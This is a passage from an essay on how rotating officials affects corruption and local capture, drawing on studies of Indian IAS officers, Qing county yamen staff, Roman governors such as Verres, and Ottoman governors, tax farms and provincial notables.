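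Bhavnani and Lee used the 1991 and 2001 censuses to measure the share of villages with a high school in about 300 districts. They compared changes in each district's share with changes in the proportion of officers' time there that was served by people from the state.

Senior officers can lobby for the districts they want, so the researchers relied on officers in their first five years, whom states tend to post by arbitrary rules. In 2013, for example, Andhra Pradesh took almost all its new recruits in alphabetical order and matched them to districts numbered clockwise around the map.

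A rise of one standard deviation (27 percentage points) in the share of local officers increased the share of villages with a high school by 0.6 percentage points, an improvement of about 4.6% on the average of 13%. In a district of median size, that came to about eight extra schools in a decade, compared with the 40 or so that an average district built anyway. The share of local officers had no significant effect on telephone lines, which district officers did not control, so the result probably does not just reflect places that were developing faster.

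Local officers brought no discernible gain in districts where fewer than about 20% of people could read in 1971, or in districts where few people bought newspapers. Bhavnani and Lee argue that villagers have little direct hold over an elite officer but can vote out the politicians who control his next posting. To use that power, villagers have to know how the officer is doing, and they are more likely to find out if they can read and get newspapers.

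This explanation is plausible, but Bhavnani and Lee did not test it directly. Places with more readers differ from others in many ways, and they could measure newspaper circulation only for whole states. They found in a national survey that educated people and newspaper readers were no more likely than others to name education as the country's most serious problem, which makes it less likely that these districts simply wanted schools more. They also warned that local officers may do less for things harder to see than a school building, such as the quality of teaching.

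### How both findings can hold

Both studies point to the same mechanism. Local ties give an officer more knowledge of a place, a greater stake in it, and more people to whom he owes favours. He is more likely to use that knowledge for the public if voters or superiors can see what he does and punish him for it, and more likely to put the favours first if they can't. High corruption and low literacy are both rough signs of weak oversight. Kerala, which has long had one of the highest literacy rates in India, and Bihar, which has long had one of the lowest, fit this account. Uttar Pradesh fits badly, because home officers did no worse there despite low literacy.

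The average results still point in opposite directions, partly because the studies measured different things. An officer who gets a school built but takes a cut of the contract would add to the count in one study and lower his honesty score in the other.

The two studies also looked at different career stages. Bhavnani and Lee studied officers in district posts, and their method relied on the youngest ones. Xu and colleagues surveyed officers with at least eight years of service, and in the more corrupt states the gap was widest near the top. Senior officers usually work in the state capital, where voters can't judge them by whether a village has a school. A government that trusted this evidence might let junior officers serve at home, then move them away before they reached the posts with the most to give out.

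Neither study shows what would happen if India let many more officers serve in their home states, because the one-third cap limited their numbers throughout. The Carnegie Endowment's *Indian Administrative Service Meets Big Data* (2016) proposed that the national and state governments discuss letting states experiment with a larger share of local officers and track their performance. The finding about home officers serving alongside one another suggests that a corrupt state would be a bad place to start such an experiment.

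The evidence from India also partly supports the Chinese rule. Bhavnani and Lee note that practically every country today has passed the 20% literacy rate at which local officers began to help, while most countries in the nineteenth century had not. Qing counties also had no elections in which people could punish a magistrate who served his relatives. Under those conditions, an emperor had good reason to appoint outsiders as magistrates.

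## Clerks, runners and private secretaries who outlasted Qing magistrates

The rule of avoidance applied to the magistrate but not to most of the people who worked under him. He was the lowest official Beijing appointed directly, and in the nineteenth century he governed an average of about 250,000 people. He relied on clerks and runners who mostly came from the county, knew it better than he did and expected to be there after he left.

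### What a new magistrate found

Wilbur (1978) considered the rule of avoidance one cause of poor county government under the Qing, partly because magistrates sometimes did not know the local dialect. Those magistrates would have needed someone from their office, the yamen, to interpret what witnesses said.

He also inherited the tax registers and lawsuit records that the clerks kept. To find out who owed tax on a field, or whether two neighbours had quarrelled over it before, he had to ask the clerks or trust their papers.

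Brown (2025), in *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up*, describes a harmless example of this dependence. Early each year the magistrate had to strike a clay ox in front of a crowd to mark the start of spring. In 1887 the official diviner of Nanbu County, Sichuan, arranged the ox, costumes, performers and labourers. He knew what the crowd expected, which most newly arrived magistrates did not, and his job was to make the magistrate look competent. Magistrates needed similar help with lawsuits and taxes, where local people had more to gain from influencing the helper.

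### The people in the yamen

The clerks worked in specialised offices. The office of punishment, for example, examined injured people and wrote a description of each wound for the magistrate. Clerks also turned his brief instructions into formal summonses. The county had few official posts, only twelve in Nanbu in 1849, and clerks and runners far outnumbered the men who held them.

Runners served summonses, investigated complaints, made arrests and helped collect taxes. They were generally permanent residents of the county. Huang (2014), in *Between Informal Mediation and Formal Adjudication*, cites an 1888 source on their pay in Xinzhu, a county in Qing-ruled Taiwan. A runner there received 6.3 silver yuan a year and had to live on gifts and what he could squeeze out of people.

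Private secretaries earned far more. The same source gives 1,000 yuan a year for the magistrate's legal secretary, about 160 times a runner's pay, and 800 for his tax secretary. Magistrates hired these men themselves. Tsai notes in *The Legal Ethos of Late Imperial China* that many were scholars who had failed the civil service examinations and made a living by advising officials.

Chen (2015), in *Legal Specialists and Judicial Administration in Late Imperial China, 1651-1912*, estimates that about 3,000 trained legal secretaries worked in any given year between 1711 and 1911, an average of just under two for each of China's roughly 1,650 local governments. Chen regards them as the de facto judges in probably most of these places.

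The secretaries outlasted magistrates in a different way from the clerks. Chen's estimate of 30,000 legal secretaries over the two centuries assumes that each worked for about twenty years. Because magistrates moved so often, a secretary would have changed employers several times over such a career or followed one employer through several counties. He was an outsider, like the magistrate, and his knowledge of the law was useful anywhere. Secretaries passed on that knowledge partly in handwritten manuals they kept private. A clerk's knowledge of which families owned which fields was useful in only one county, which gave him a strong reason to stay.

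A magistrate also brought personal servants, whom he could post at the gate or tell to watch the clerks. They depended on him for their living and had no relatives nearby, so he could use them as a check on the local staff. But they knew the county no better than he did, and local people could bribe them too.

### How a lawsuit reached the magistrate

Huang studied 628 lawsuits over land, debt, marriage and inheritance. They came from Ba County in Sichuan, Baodi County near Beijing, and Danshui and Xinzhu in Taiwan. Only 221 of them, about a third, reached a formal hearing. Magistrates had real power at these hearings and ruled outright for one side in 170 of them. The staff had most of their influence before the hearing.

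A lawsuit began with a complaint on a printed form that had room for about 300 characters. The magistrate wrote a comment on it, often only a few words, and usually ordered a summons or an investigation. The table lists the steps that followed and the fees for them that the historian Dai Yanhui, cited by Huang, found in late Qing Taiwan.

| Step | Who handled it | Usual charge | What they could affect |
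|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and filing the complaint | Scribe and office staff | 0.4–0.7 yuan for the scribe, 0.4–0.5 to file, plus the cost of the form | The wording of the claim |
| Examining injuries | Office of punishment | None listed | How serious a fight appeared |
| Summons | Clerk who drafted it, runners who delivered it | 0.3–1.0 yuan | Whether and when people came to court |
| Investigation | Runners, often with a village headman | Meals and payments to the runners | What the magistrate learned |
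| Hearing | Magistrate, with staff present | 3–4 yuan, often more and sometimes over 100 | The cost of going on |

Even the cheapest hearing cost about half a runner's official annual pay. The printed forms show which abuses magistrates expected. Forms in Taiwan and in nineteenth-century Ba County stated that any scribe who altered the content of a complaint would be punished. The Taiwanese forms also forbade clerks and runners to have other people file lawsuits for them.

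### The case of the moved ditch

In the fifth lunar month of 1888, Xiao Chunkui complained to the Xinzhu court about his neighbour, Lin Jiao. He said that after a recent flood Lin had gained land by filling in a ditch on his own side and digging a new one on Xiao's.

The magistrate asked for Xiao's deed. Xiao petitioned again nine days after the complaint, and the magistrate ordered runners to investigate. A week later, two runners reported that they could find no evidence of new digging. About two months after that, Xiao accused them of taking a bribe from Lin and asked for different runners. The magistrate saw no need to replace them but ordered a further investigation. In the eleventh month, the one runner still alive reported that he had now found some signs of a new ditch.

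Xiao took this as vindication and repeated his accusation, and the magistrate assigned two new runners. Four and a half months later, they reported that crops now covered the spot, so they could not tell whether there had been an old ditch there. The magistrate told them to question local residents. In the fifth month of 1889, a year after the complaint, they replied that the ditch might have moved. The magistrate noted that he would wait for Xiao to petition again, and the file ends there.

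Huang infers that Lin had bribed both pairs of runners. The file cannot prove this, since the court was overloaded, its runners were slow in many cases, and a planted field may really hide an old ditch. But the delay helped Lin whatever its cause, because he could farm over the evidence in the ground. Everything the magistrate learned about the site, apart from Xiao's own claims, came through the runners. A legal secretary paid 1,000 yuan a year could have told the magistrate what the law required if Lin had moved the ditch, but not whether Lin had moved it.

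### Why the magistrate could not tell

As a precaution, magistrates routinely sent more than one runner on an errand. They often asked the village headman, an unpaid go-between whom the community nominated and the magistrate confirmed, to report as well. A false report then required several people to agree on it.

In Baodi in 1882, Feng Zhihe sued his cousin Feng Fude, a wealthy man with a military title, for encroaching on his land. Nine days later Zhihe's father petitioned that Fude had injured his son and had a criminal record. Two days after that, the runners and the headman jointly reported that they had marked out the two plots and that both sides wished to end the suit. The magistrate cancelled the summons. Huang thinks it quite possible that Fude had bribed them all.

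Runners' reports could also settle a dispute fairly. In Xinzhu in 1890 a woman accused the mother of her former daughter-in-law of kidnapping the girl, apparently to extort money. The runners confirmed the mother's account, and the accuser gave in before any hearing. A magistrate could check that report no better than the one on the Fengs.

Of the 628 files, 264 end without a recorded outcome. Of those, 154 stop after the magistrate issued a summons, and another 38 stop after the runners reported that they could not find someone. Huang suspects that runners sabotaged a substantial share of these 192 cases, though he calls this speculation. Many others probably ended in a private settlement, because going to court pushed relatives and neighbours to mediate, and people who had settled often did not tell the court. Runners were not expected to report settlements either, so a file in which a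 defendant had paid a runner to lose the summons could look the same as one in which the parties had settled.

In 1765 the Qing government added a rule to the legal code requiring magistrates to judge minor disputes themselves instead of passing them to village headmen. Huang found no magistrate breaking this rule in the Ba County files, which end in 1853. In Baodi, where most files date from the second half of the nineteenth century, magistrates handed 6 of 118 cases to runners or headmen to settle. In Taiwan, where most files are later still, they handed over 31 of 202. Runners and headmen could decide these cases without deceiving the magistrate. Huang attributes the change to growing caseloads.

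### Officials who stayed

Some of the people who stayed were minor officials who served below the magistrate in each county, such as a physician, the heads of the Buddhist and Daoist clergy, and a diviner known as the yin-yang officer, who chose favourable dates for ceremonies and building works and supervised the county's fortune-tellers. Brown notes that the rule of avoidance did not apply to these men. The magistrate nominated a local candidate for the post, and higher authorities confirmed him.

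In Changtai County, on the south-east coast, the records for 1648 to 1687 name four yin-yang officers (official diviners), who served about ten years on average, and nine magistrates, who served just over four. Brown warns that both lists are probably incomplete. Chu and Saywell found much shorter postings for magistrates, so the Changtai list probably omits some, such as temporary appointees. If the list of yin-yang officers is even less complete, the gap in tenure between the two posts may be smaller than it looks.

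The evidence of long service is firmer in other places. In Xi County, Henan, seven generations of the Meng family held the diviner's post for more than 150 years. Brown suspects that people there around 1800 might not have known their magistrate's surname but did know that the diviner was a Meng.

Beijing required each new holder to register, even when a son followed his father, but families got around this rule. In 1885 the Board of Rites, the ministry responsible for these posts, sent a notice to Nanbu listing the abuses it had found. Some descendants of men who had died in office were serving under the dead men's papers. In other cases provincial officials had rejected an appointment and the county had hidden this. The county had also issued certificates without sending the required documents for approval. The ministry could not control how long such officials served if it did not know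 who they were.

Magistrates had limited power to remove them. An administrative handbook of 1790 warned against dismissing junior officials arbitrarily, probably because ambitious newcomers were tempted to. Such a warning protects competent people from a magistrate who wants to install his own followers, but also protects those who have learned to manage each new magistrate.

### How fees paid for the office

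Public money paid for very little of the yamen's work. The yin-yang officer received no salary and lived mainly on fees from clients and from the fortune-tellers he supervised. Private work paid so well that many of these officers chose to pay eight taels of silver rather than travel to the provincial capital to help run the examinations. In 1903 an official in Sichuan complained that yin-yang officers often took more than ten times the legal amount from local diviners.

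Magistrates depended on fees too. Hickey explains in *Fee-Taking, Salary Reform, and the Structure of State Power* that official salaries did not cover the cost of obtaining and holding a post, so officials routinely collected customary fees that no statute prescribed, both from the people they governed and from their own subordinates. A magistrate who stopped his staff from charging litigants might therefore have cut his own income, and he would still have needed staff to deliver summonses.

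The Yongzheng emperor tried to replace this system in the 1720s. *The Magistrate's Tael* (Zelin, 1984) describes how he let officials collect a fixed surcharge on the land and head taxes and keep the money in the province, where it paid for much higher official salaries and a fund for public expenses. Zelin argues that the reform removed the need for institutionalised corruption among officials while it worked, but it had broken down by the nineteenth century. She attributes this partly to the next emperor's ambivalence and more to the limits that China's economy and society placed on state finances.

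By Brown's account, the government also paid the emperor's new salaries only to officials from the first rank down to the upper grade of the seventh, which was the magistrate's. Clerks, runners and diviners ranked lower or had no rank, so they went on living from fees, even though they stayed in place when the magistrate left.

### Predators or administrators

According to a review of *Talons and Teeth*, officials and local elites most often labelled clerks and runners corrupt vermin, partly because these staff worked outside the official bureaucracy. Families seem to have shared this contempt. Brown found that examination candidates listed diviners and physicians among the ancestors in their family histories, but few or no clerks and runners.

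Much of this testimony came from people who had a reason to blame the clerks. A magistrate whose county was behind on its taxes could blame them, as could his successor. The central government could blame them for problems that resulted from its own refusal to pay them.

In *Talons and Teeth*, the historian Bradly Reed (2000) used the yamen's own records from Ba County to check the complaints and study how clerks and runners recruited, organised and disciplined themselves. He found informal, partly independent procedures that were highly structured and often broke the law, and he called this system an "irreducible component" of local government. He also acknowledged that clerks and runners sometimes deserved their bad reputation.

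Reed's appendices suggest how formal these arrangements were. They include an agreement among the clerks on mutual support and the assignment of legal cases, another among the district runners on dividing cases, and regulations on case fees. The clerks and runners presumably regarded lawsuits as income, since they drew up rules for sharing them. Fixed shares and fees would have given each clerk a reason to stop a greedy colleague from driving litigants away, and litigants would have known roughly what to expect. The arrangement also resembles a cartel, since a litigant who disliked one runner's price could not easily go to another.

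Both readings can be true of one county. The staff's own rules would have limited how much each of them took, but did not oblige anyone to keep the magistrate informed. Of Huang's 308 files from Ba County, 109 end with a summons, a much larger share than in Baodi or Taiwan, though private settlements may account for many of them. Reed's evidence is mostly about how orderly the office was, not how well informed the magistrate was.

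Reed's findings also explain why a reforming magistrate could do so little. The staff had their own way of recruiting people, dividing work and paying for it, so he would have had to build a replacement before his next posting. Dismissing the worst of them and hiring others would have been enough only if the staff had been merely a collection of petty thieves.

### Who gained when the magistrate left

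Rotation made it hard to keep bribing the same magistrate but hardly affected his staff. Someone who bribed a clerk could expect to deal with him, or with colleagues who knew of the arrangement, for decades, so bribing a clerk was safer than bribing a magistrate.

The magistrate kept his formal powers to overrule a clerk, replace a runner or have him beaten. One magistrate in Taiwan had a runner given 100 blows for failing to bring people to court, but that case went no further either. To use these powers well, a magistrate had to know which reports were false and which files were missing, and the people who could tell him were often the ones he needed to punish. Direct petitions from litigants, such as Xiao's, gave him some independent information, but he still had to send a runner to check them.

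Rotating only the head of an office therefore shifts discretion to whoever holds its records. The effect is stronger when the head stays only briefly, knows little about the place when he arrives, and has staff who control most of what he reads. All three conditions held in a typical Qing county. Rotating magistrates even faster would have given them less time to befriend local families, but also less time to find out which of their clerks had already done so.

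## Short terms for Roman and Ottoman governors

Rotation can also change how much an official takes from the people he governs. A governor who spends *P* on gifts, bribes or an election campaign to win a post, and holds it for *T* years, must take *P*/*T* a year to break even. In a hypothetical case, a governor who spends 100 would have to take 100 a year in a one-year post, but only about 33 a year in a three-year post.

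This assumes that the price of a post doesn't depend on the length of the term. Buyers should offer less for one year than for three, and if the price fell in proportion, *P*/*T* would stay the same. But some costs don't shrink with the term, such as moving a household to a distant province or hiring lawyers afterwards. A buyer can also pay a three-year price and lose the post after one year.

A governor will want at least to break even, and a greedy one will take more. The prospect of next year's income may hold him back. Suppose that seizing a farmer's plough ox brings in 10 now, while leaving it lets the governor collect an extra 20 next year. He leaves it if his chance *r* of still being in post next year is at least one half. A governor who stays three years on average has an *r* of two thirds and leaves the ox, while one who stays a year and a half has an *r* of one third and takes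 it.

The same *r* determined whether an official would honour a bribe, so faster transfers weaken corrupt promises but also give a governor less reason to leave the farmer his ox.

### Verres in Sicily

The Roman Republic normally appointed governors for one year, but the Senate could extend their terms. Gaius Verres went to Sicily for a one-year term in 73 BC. According to Sabidius (2010), in *Cicero extracts from fifth verrine*, he stayed for three years because Spartacus's slave revolt in Italy left Rome short of replacements.

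Most of the evidence about his time there comes from his prosecutor, the orator Cicero. Famous Trials' *Cicero Accuses Verres* reports the charge that Verres paid 300,000 sesterces to professional bribers to win the city magistracy he held just before Sicily. That bribe is the closest thing to *P* in his case. In Sicily he allegedly charged illegal fees whenever he sold the right to collect the grain tithe, which the prosecution put at perhaps 500,000 sesterces over the three years. The prosecution treated these fees as a minor item, yet they alone would have repaid the bribe, so the need to break even explains little of what Verres took.

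The cost of defending himself afterwards probably mattered more. Rome had a permanent court that tried former governors for extortion, and it had already convicted and exiled Dolabella, partly on Verres's testimony. In 70 BC the jurors were senators, many of whom had governed provinces or hoped to. Cicero claimed in *In C. Verrem* that many witnesses had heard Verres say he would do very well if he kept one year's gains, since the rest would go to his defenders and his judges.

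If the story is true, Verres put the price of an acquittal at about two years' plunder. A governor with only one year in Sicily would have had to take three times as much in that year to pay that price and keep the same profit. The court must have frightened some governors into behaving better. But for a man already determined to steal, buying an acquittal was another fixed cost, and a short term gave him less time to recover it.

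Provincials could also struggle to bring a case. Cicero said that Verres's successor as governor and his staff threatened Sicilians who wanted to send deputations to Rome. The case went ahead anyway, and Verres went into exile before the trial ended.

A one-year limit would have spared Sicily two years of Verres. Short terms limit the damage that an unusually bad governor can do, but they also make each ordinary governor recover his costs quickly.

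Julius Caesar was presumably more concerned that another governor would seize power as he had. His command in Gaul had lasted nearly a decade and given him the army he used to do it. He later limited former praetors, the second-highest magistrates, to one year in a province and former consuls to two.

### Tiberius and the flies

The emperor Tiberius (AD 14–37) preferred long postings. Judea had three governors between AD 6 and about 15. Josephus, in *The Antiquities of the Jews, 18.143–18.239*, a history written later in the first century, reports that Tiberius sent only two more, Valerius Gratus and Pontius Pilate, in 22 years.

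When friends asked Tiberius why he was slow to replace governors, he said that all governors were inclined to take as much as they could. Those who expected a short stay, and did not know when it would end, hurried to fleece the people, while those who stayed long enough eventually had their fill. He compared them to flies on a wounded man's sores. The man asked a bystander not to drive the flies away, because they were already full of his blood and no longer hurt him much, while fresh ones would arrive hungry and find him weaker.

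The fable depends on greed having a limit, which is doubtful. Verres doesn't seem to have slowed down in his third year. Pilate governed Judea for about ten years, and his term ended when the governor of Syria ordered him to Rome to answer complaints about killings. The argument about the ox is stronger because a governor only has to expect to collect next year's taxes, even if he is never satisfied.

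Josephus also gives reasons to doubt that Tiberius was being kind. He tells the story to illustrate the emperor's habit of putting everything off, including embassies and trials. In the same conversation, Tiberius explained that he kept prisoners waiting because a quick death would relieve their misery. The fable may have been an excuse for delays in replacing governors. Even so, it shows that ancient readers knew the case against short terms.

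### How long a governor should stay

Cassius Dio, a senator who had governed provinces himself, wrote in the early third century. In *Roman History* 52.23, part of a speech he wrote for an adviser to Augustus, the first emperor, the adviser recommends terms of three to five years. The adviser argues that officials with shorter terms leave before they can use what they have learned, while those with much longer terms often grow conceited and rebel.

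The adviser adds that nobody should hold important posts one after another, because a man who governs several provinces in a row holds power for as long as one who stays in a single province. This is a good objection to rotation as a safeguard against ambition. Moving a general from one army to another breaks his ties to the first but doesn't get him used to having no army. The adviser wanted governors to go home between posts and live as ordinary citizens.

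He also proposed salaries, since men could not live abroad on their own money. A salary reduces what a governor has to take from the province to get by, but it does not address the money he spent to win the post. Augustus dealt with part of that problem, according to Cassius Dio, by barring senators from the draw for provinces until five years after they had held office in Rome. A candidate who had borrowed heavily to win an election could no longer count on a province to pay off his creditors quickly.

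In Dio's speech, changing governors too often harmed the provincials, while leaving one in office too long put the emperor's throne at risk. An emperor who feared revolt therefore had a reason to keep terms short, even if that meant tolerating some plunder.

Limits on tenure could not remove the danger of a revolt by an official with local ties, as Rome saw in 175. Livius' *Avidius Cassius* records that Cassius became supreme commander of the Roman forces in the East in 172. His family came from Syria, and his mother was descended from Herod the Great and the kings of Commagene, a former kingdom nearby. He declared himself emperor in April 175, and his officers murdered him that July. The government of Marcus Aurelius then banned men from governing the province they came from, much as China's rule of avoidance did. The ban did not protect provinces from governors who were outsiders with debts.

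### Shorter and shorter Ottoman terms

The Ottoman sultans faced the same choice on a larger scale. By the late eighteenth century they ruled about 30 million people in the Balkans, Anatolia and the Arab lands. A *sancakbeyi* governed each district, and a *beylerbeyi* governed the province it belonged to. Judges (*kadı*) supervised smaller areas and also reported to Istanbul. In the sixteenth century, governors lived mainly on tax revenue the sultan assigned them from the places they ran.

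The historian Metin Kunt used appointment registers to trace Ottoman governors' careers from 1550 to 1650. Abu-el-Haj's hostile review, *Metin Kunt, The Sultan's Servants* (1986), quotes his finding that the sultans did not let district governors stay in one post for long, and that terms grew shorter still in the seventeenth century. These governors could lose a post at any time of year. Demirci's *Collectors of Avariz and Nüzul Levies* gives a later count for Karaman, a province in central Anatolia. The table compares these figures with those for Judea and for Kanizsa, a province on the Hungarian frontier.

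| Post | Period | Governors or judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judea under Augustus and just after | AD 6–15 | Three governors, about three years each |
| Judea under Tiberius | AD 15–36 | Two governors, about eleven years each |
| Ottoman districts | Around 1570 | 70% dismissed within three years |
| Kanizsa | 1600–1690 | 57 governors, about 19 months each |
| Karaman | 1683–1703 | 17 governors, about 14 months each |
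| Judge at Manastır, in the Balkans | Eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries | Rarely more than a year |

The averages for Karaman and Kanizsa are the number of years divided by the number of governors, so they don't show long or very short stays. They are also for provinces, while the 1570 figure is for districts. Still, the fall from around three years to little more than one is large, and it matches complaints from the time.

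Abu-el-Haj warned against relying on those complaints. Kochu Bey, an official who blamed short terms for many of the empire's troubles in the 1630s, wanted to restore an order he had expected to benefit from. The registers are more neutral, but they give the dates of appointments and dismissals without the reasons, so a reader can't tell whether the sultan moved a governor to prevent local ties or a better-connected rival took his post.

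Kunt also found that many governors kept working in the same region. Their moves, like those of Indian officers within one state, therefore probably weakened their ties to any one town more than their ties to the regional elite.

### The cost of staying in office

An Ottoman governor had to pay for a household of officials, servants and soldiers, partly because the sultan expected him to bring troops on campaign. He could not easily dismiss them when he lost a post, since he would need them for the next one. He might wait months or years for that post because there were more candidates than governorships.

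These costs change how much a governor must take to break even. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a post costs 100 to obtain and a household costs 20 a year. A governor who serves for three years and goes straight to another post must take about 53 a year. One who serves for a year and then waits a year must take 140 while in office, 2.6 times as much. The wait adds to this amount because one year of income has to cover two years of household spending.

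Kunt thought that short terms and long waits obviously hurt governors financially. Abu-el-Haj replied that his data did not show this and that some men received the income of a district as a pension. But he also described people treating offices as income and buying, selling or even bequeathing them. Neither historian gives a series of prices, so their work cannot show whether *P* fell as *T* did.

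Ursinus (2012), in *The Transformation of the Ottoman Fiscal Regime*, explains that Ottoman governors tended to collect extra dues from the population for their hired infantry and cavalry or let the troops live off the land. Early in the eighteenth century the government replaced these demands with two official levies, one for wartime and one for peace. The peacetime levy was meant to let governors keep their troops without extorting money to pay them.

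The judge and an official from Istanbul supervised the wartime levy, but village elders and local notables, known as *ayan*, helped decide what each place would pay and collect it. The historian Halil İnalcık, whom Ursinus quotes, considered this one of the main reasons notables came to dominate local administration. In trying to protect people from passing governors, the government gave more work to residents it could not transfer.

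### Who knew how many people paid tax

The Ottoman government had once kept detailed registers of taxpayers, their land and what it produced. By the mid-seventeenth century it could no longer keep track of who lived where. Instead it gave each district a quota of "tax houses", which had become units of account rather than real households. Local representatives bargained over the quota and then divided it among villages and families.

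Ursinus quotes a memoir by Matija Nenadović, whose father was one of three Serbian headmen in the district of Valjevo in the late eighteenth century. The headmen told a new governor that the district had 750 taxable households, and they kept to that figure. Each registered household owed about 100 *kuruş*, a silver coin, at every half-yearly assessment. The headmen divided the total among all the married men who actually lived there, so each paid only eight to ten *kuruş*. The true number of taxpayers must have been about ten times the official one.

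Other Ottomans in the area knew this but did not tell the governor. When he announced the tax, the headmen brought prosperous farmers, dressed in their poorest clothes, to his residence to plead for a reduction, and he usually lowered it a little. A governor who expected to leave soon had little reason to spend months counting households, and his successor would have received the same number.

Here the benefit went mostly to ordinary taxpayers. The headmen controlled the information the governor received, so villagers paid less tax. Elsewhere, landowners used the same kind of knowledge to benefit themselves.

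Governors also left much of the work to deputies, called *müsellim*, whom they increasingly chose from local families. A deputy could collect revenue while the governor was on campaign or had not yet arrived, and he was still there when the next governor needed a deputy. According to Kunt, this reliance helped produce the powerful notables of the eighteenth century. Abu-el-Haj objected that Ottoman administration had always worked through alliances with local elites. Short terms can't have created these elites, but they may have made governors more dependent on them.

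### Tax farms for life

The wars had emptied the Ottoman treasury, and nearly every year of the seventeenth century ended in a deficit. The government raised money by tax farming, in which investors bid for the right to collect a tax and kept whatever they collected above the agreed sum. A tax farmer with a short contract, like a governor with a short term, had an incentive to collect as much as he could quickly, because he had paid in advance and someone else might hold the right the next year.

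In 1695 the Ottoman government began to sell tax farms for life. *Osmanlı malikâne düzeninin hukuki temelleri*, a study of the legal basis for these contracts, notes that leading jurists had considered ordinary tax farms illegitimate. But the empire's chief jurist approved the life-term version as necessary and consistent with Egyptian custom. The holder could treat the revenue almost as his own property.

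The holder of a life-term tax farm who expected to collect from the same village for twenty years had good reason to leave farmers their oxen. Ursinus partly credits these farms with ending the treasury's deficits as long as the empire avoided major wars. But life tenure also made the holders hard to remove. *Ottoman Ayan*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes notables who passed tax farms from one generation to the next, and others who stopped sending revenue to Istanbul.

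Salzmann's *Tocqueville in the Ottoman Empire* (2004) reproduces two pages from a register of life-term contracts for the province of Diyarbekir. Clerks used the register from 1697 to 1793 and linked the entries for successive contract holders with pen strokes. A province that changed governors as often as Karaman would have had about eighty governors in that time.

Not every holder of tax-collecting rights was local. *The Scholarly Families and the Life-long Tax Régime* lists merchant-bankers who lent notables money to buy these rights, and the households of viziers (the sultan's ministers) whose consent a notable needed for his position. Powerful people in Istanbul therefore had a financial interest in keeping provincial notables in place. A new governor who wanted to break a local family might have less influence at court than its creditors and patrons.

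### Rüstem Bey of Manastır

Landowners in Manastır, now Bitola in North Macedonia, built up private farms from land that had once supported the sultan's cavalry. At one point almost a third of the district's adult men lived on these farms. The owners got the farms exempted for a time from the district's shared taxes, so the remaining free villages had to pay more, which gave more peasants a reason to move to the farms.

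The landowners then became intermediaries for the remaining villages, advancing the tax money and collecting it later for a fee. In the early nineteenth century one of them, Zaimzade Rüstem Bey, was responsible for more households than anyone else in the district, though few of them lived on his own farms.

Ursinus reproduces a contract in which the villagers of Belacrkva appeared before the judge, dismissed their previous intermediary and appointed Rüstem Bey. He would advance their taxes each year, they would repay him at the end of the year, and he would receive 1,000 piastres for his services. The villagers could cancel the agreement. They had some power over him, at least on paper, because other landowners were competing for the same business.

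Rüstem Bey also served twice as deputy governor of Rumeli, the province that covered much of the Balkans. By then the post regularly went to landowners from Manastır. The state's highest representative in the province after the governor-general was thus one of the main people it had to negotiate with over taxes.

The judge at Manastır came from elsewhere and rarely stayed more than a year. He presided over a council on which the landowners sat and voted. Istanbul no longer supplied usable tax registers, so the landowners compiled their own lists of households and settled them with him. Like the clerks in a Qing county, they controlled what a temporary official could know. Unlike the clerks, who lived on fees, they owned land, lent money and held office.

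### When notables became governors

By the 1790s most high-ranking provincial officials, especially in the Balkans, were rich notables with their own troops. *In the Name of the Sultan* (2012) examines an exception, Hacı Mustafa Pasha, a career bureaucrat who governed Belgrade from 1793 to 1801. Sultan Selim III sent him there to help restore central control. The janissaries, the sultan's old infantry corps, had become a political force in many towns. Mustafa Pasha stayed much longer than most governors of the previous century, but he had less local power than the janissaries, and they killed him in 1801.

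In other places too, local support could decide how long a governor lasted. In *Dependent Power*, Sanders (2019) studied the governors of Constantine, in what is now Algeria, from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. Governors who married into a prominent local family gained the political and military backing they needed, and those without such ties did not last long. Local elites helped choose and remove governors.

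A governor may become captured because he stays for a long time, but a governor at Constantine stayed for a long time partly because he had been willing to marry into local society. This complicates any comparison between short and long terms, because dates of service alone don't show whether local ties were a cause or a result of a long term.

### The agreement of 1808

The notables' position rested on contracts and favours that the sultan could withdraw. He could confiscate a notable's wealth or send troops to kill him, and this threat was common enough to shape notables' behaviour. Yaycioglu's *Partners of the Empire* describes their dealings with the government as a series of offers and counteroffers without secure protection for contract, property or life.

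Mustafa Bayraktar, a notable from Ruse on the Danube, tried to change this. In 1807 a revolt led by janissaries overthrew Selim III and ended his "New Order", a programme of military and fiscal reform. The following summer Bayraktar marched on Istanbul, joined forces with surviving reformers and put the young Mahmud II on the throne. He became grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, and invited other notables to the capital.

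In the Deed of Alliance of September 1808, notables and officials pledged to support the sultan's government and its military reforms, and expected security for themselves and their property in return. According to Stanford News (2016), the deed was based on shared resources, collective responsibility and mutual trust. Yaycioglu told the university that notables saw themselves as "shareholders" in the empire, while the state still thought of them as servants.

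Under rotation, the ruler can move a post-holder at will. The Deed was closer to the opposite, because the ruler gave up some of that power in exchange for troops, taxes and loyalty. In the ox example, the notables wanted a higher *r*. A man who expects to keep his position has more to lose from ruining it, but he is harder to punish if he misbehaves.

The alliance did not last long enough to test that bargain. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ottoman crisis in the Age of Revolutions*, another janissary-led revolt ended the restored reforms in November 1808. Bayraktar died in the fighting. Mahmud II survived, and over the following decades he broke the power of many notables and returned to a more centralised government.

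### Decline or partnership

Historians long told this as a story of decline, in which strong sultans had controlled their governors, weaker ones let greedy local families take power, and the empire gradually lost control of the provinces. Shorter terms fitted easily into this story because seventeenth-century Ottoman writers had already blamed them for the decline.

Scholars have revised this account since the 1960s. Albert Hourani argued that notables in the Arab provinces often spoke for local people in dealings with the empire. İnalcık described an empire that decentralised without disintegrating. Yaycioglu goes further and treats notables as administrators, financiers and military contractors who became an essential part of the state. Through them, Istanbul could raise money and troops in places its own officials barely understood.

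The tax figures partly support the revisionists. The central treasury's share of all revenue fell sharply between the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but total revenue grew so much that the treasury still received more. Ursinus follows the historian Linda Darling in suggesting that the empire may have been growing richer. Most of the additional revenue stayed in the provinces, where it paid local costs and later helped notables to build their power. People in the capital and the provinces could therefore reasonably disagree about whether this was decline.

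Yaycioglu also describes rebellions, violence by notables and large confiscations during this partnership, and says that the parties never reached a lasting settlement. Not everyone in the provinces gained from it. The free villages around Manastır paid more because their richer neighbours had managed to pay less.

### How much rotation explains

Short terms probably help explain why power went to people who stayed, since the same families could tell each new governor or judge who owed tax. But several facts suggest that rotation was not the main cause.

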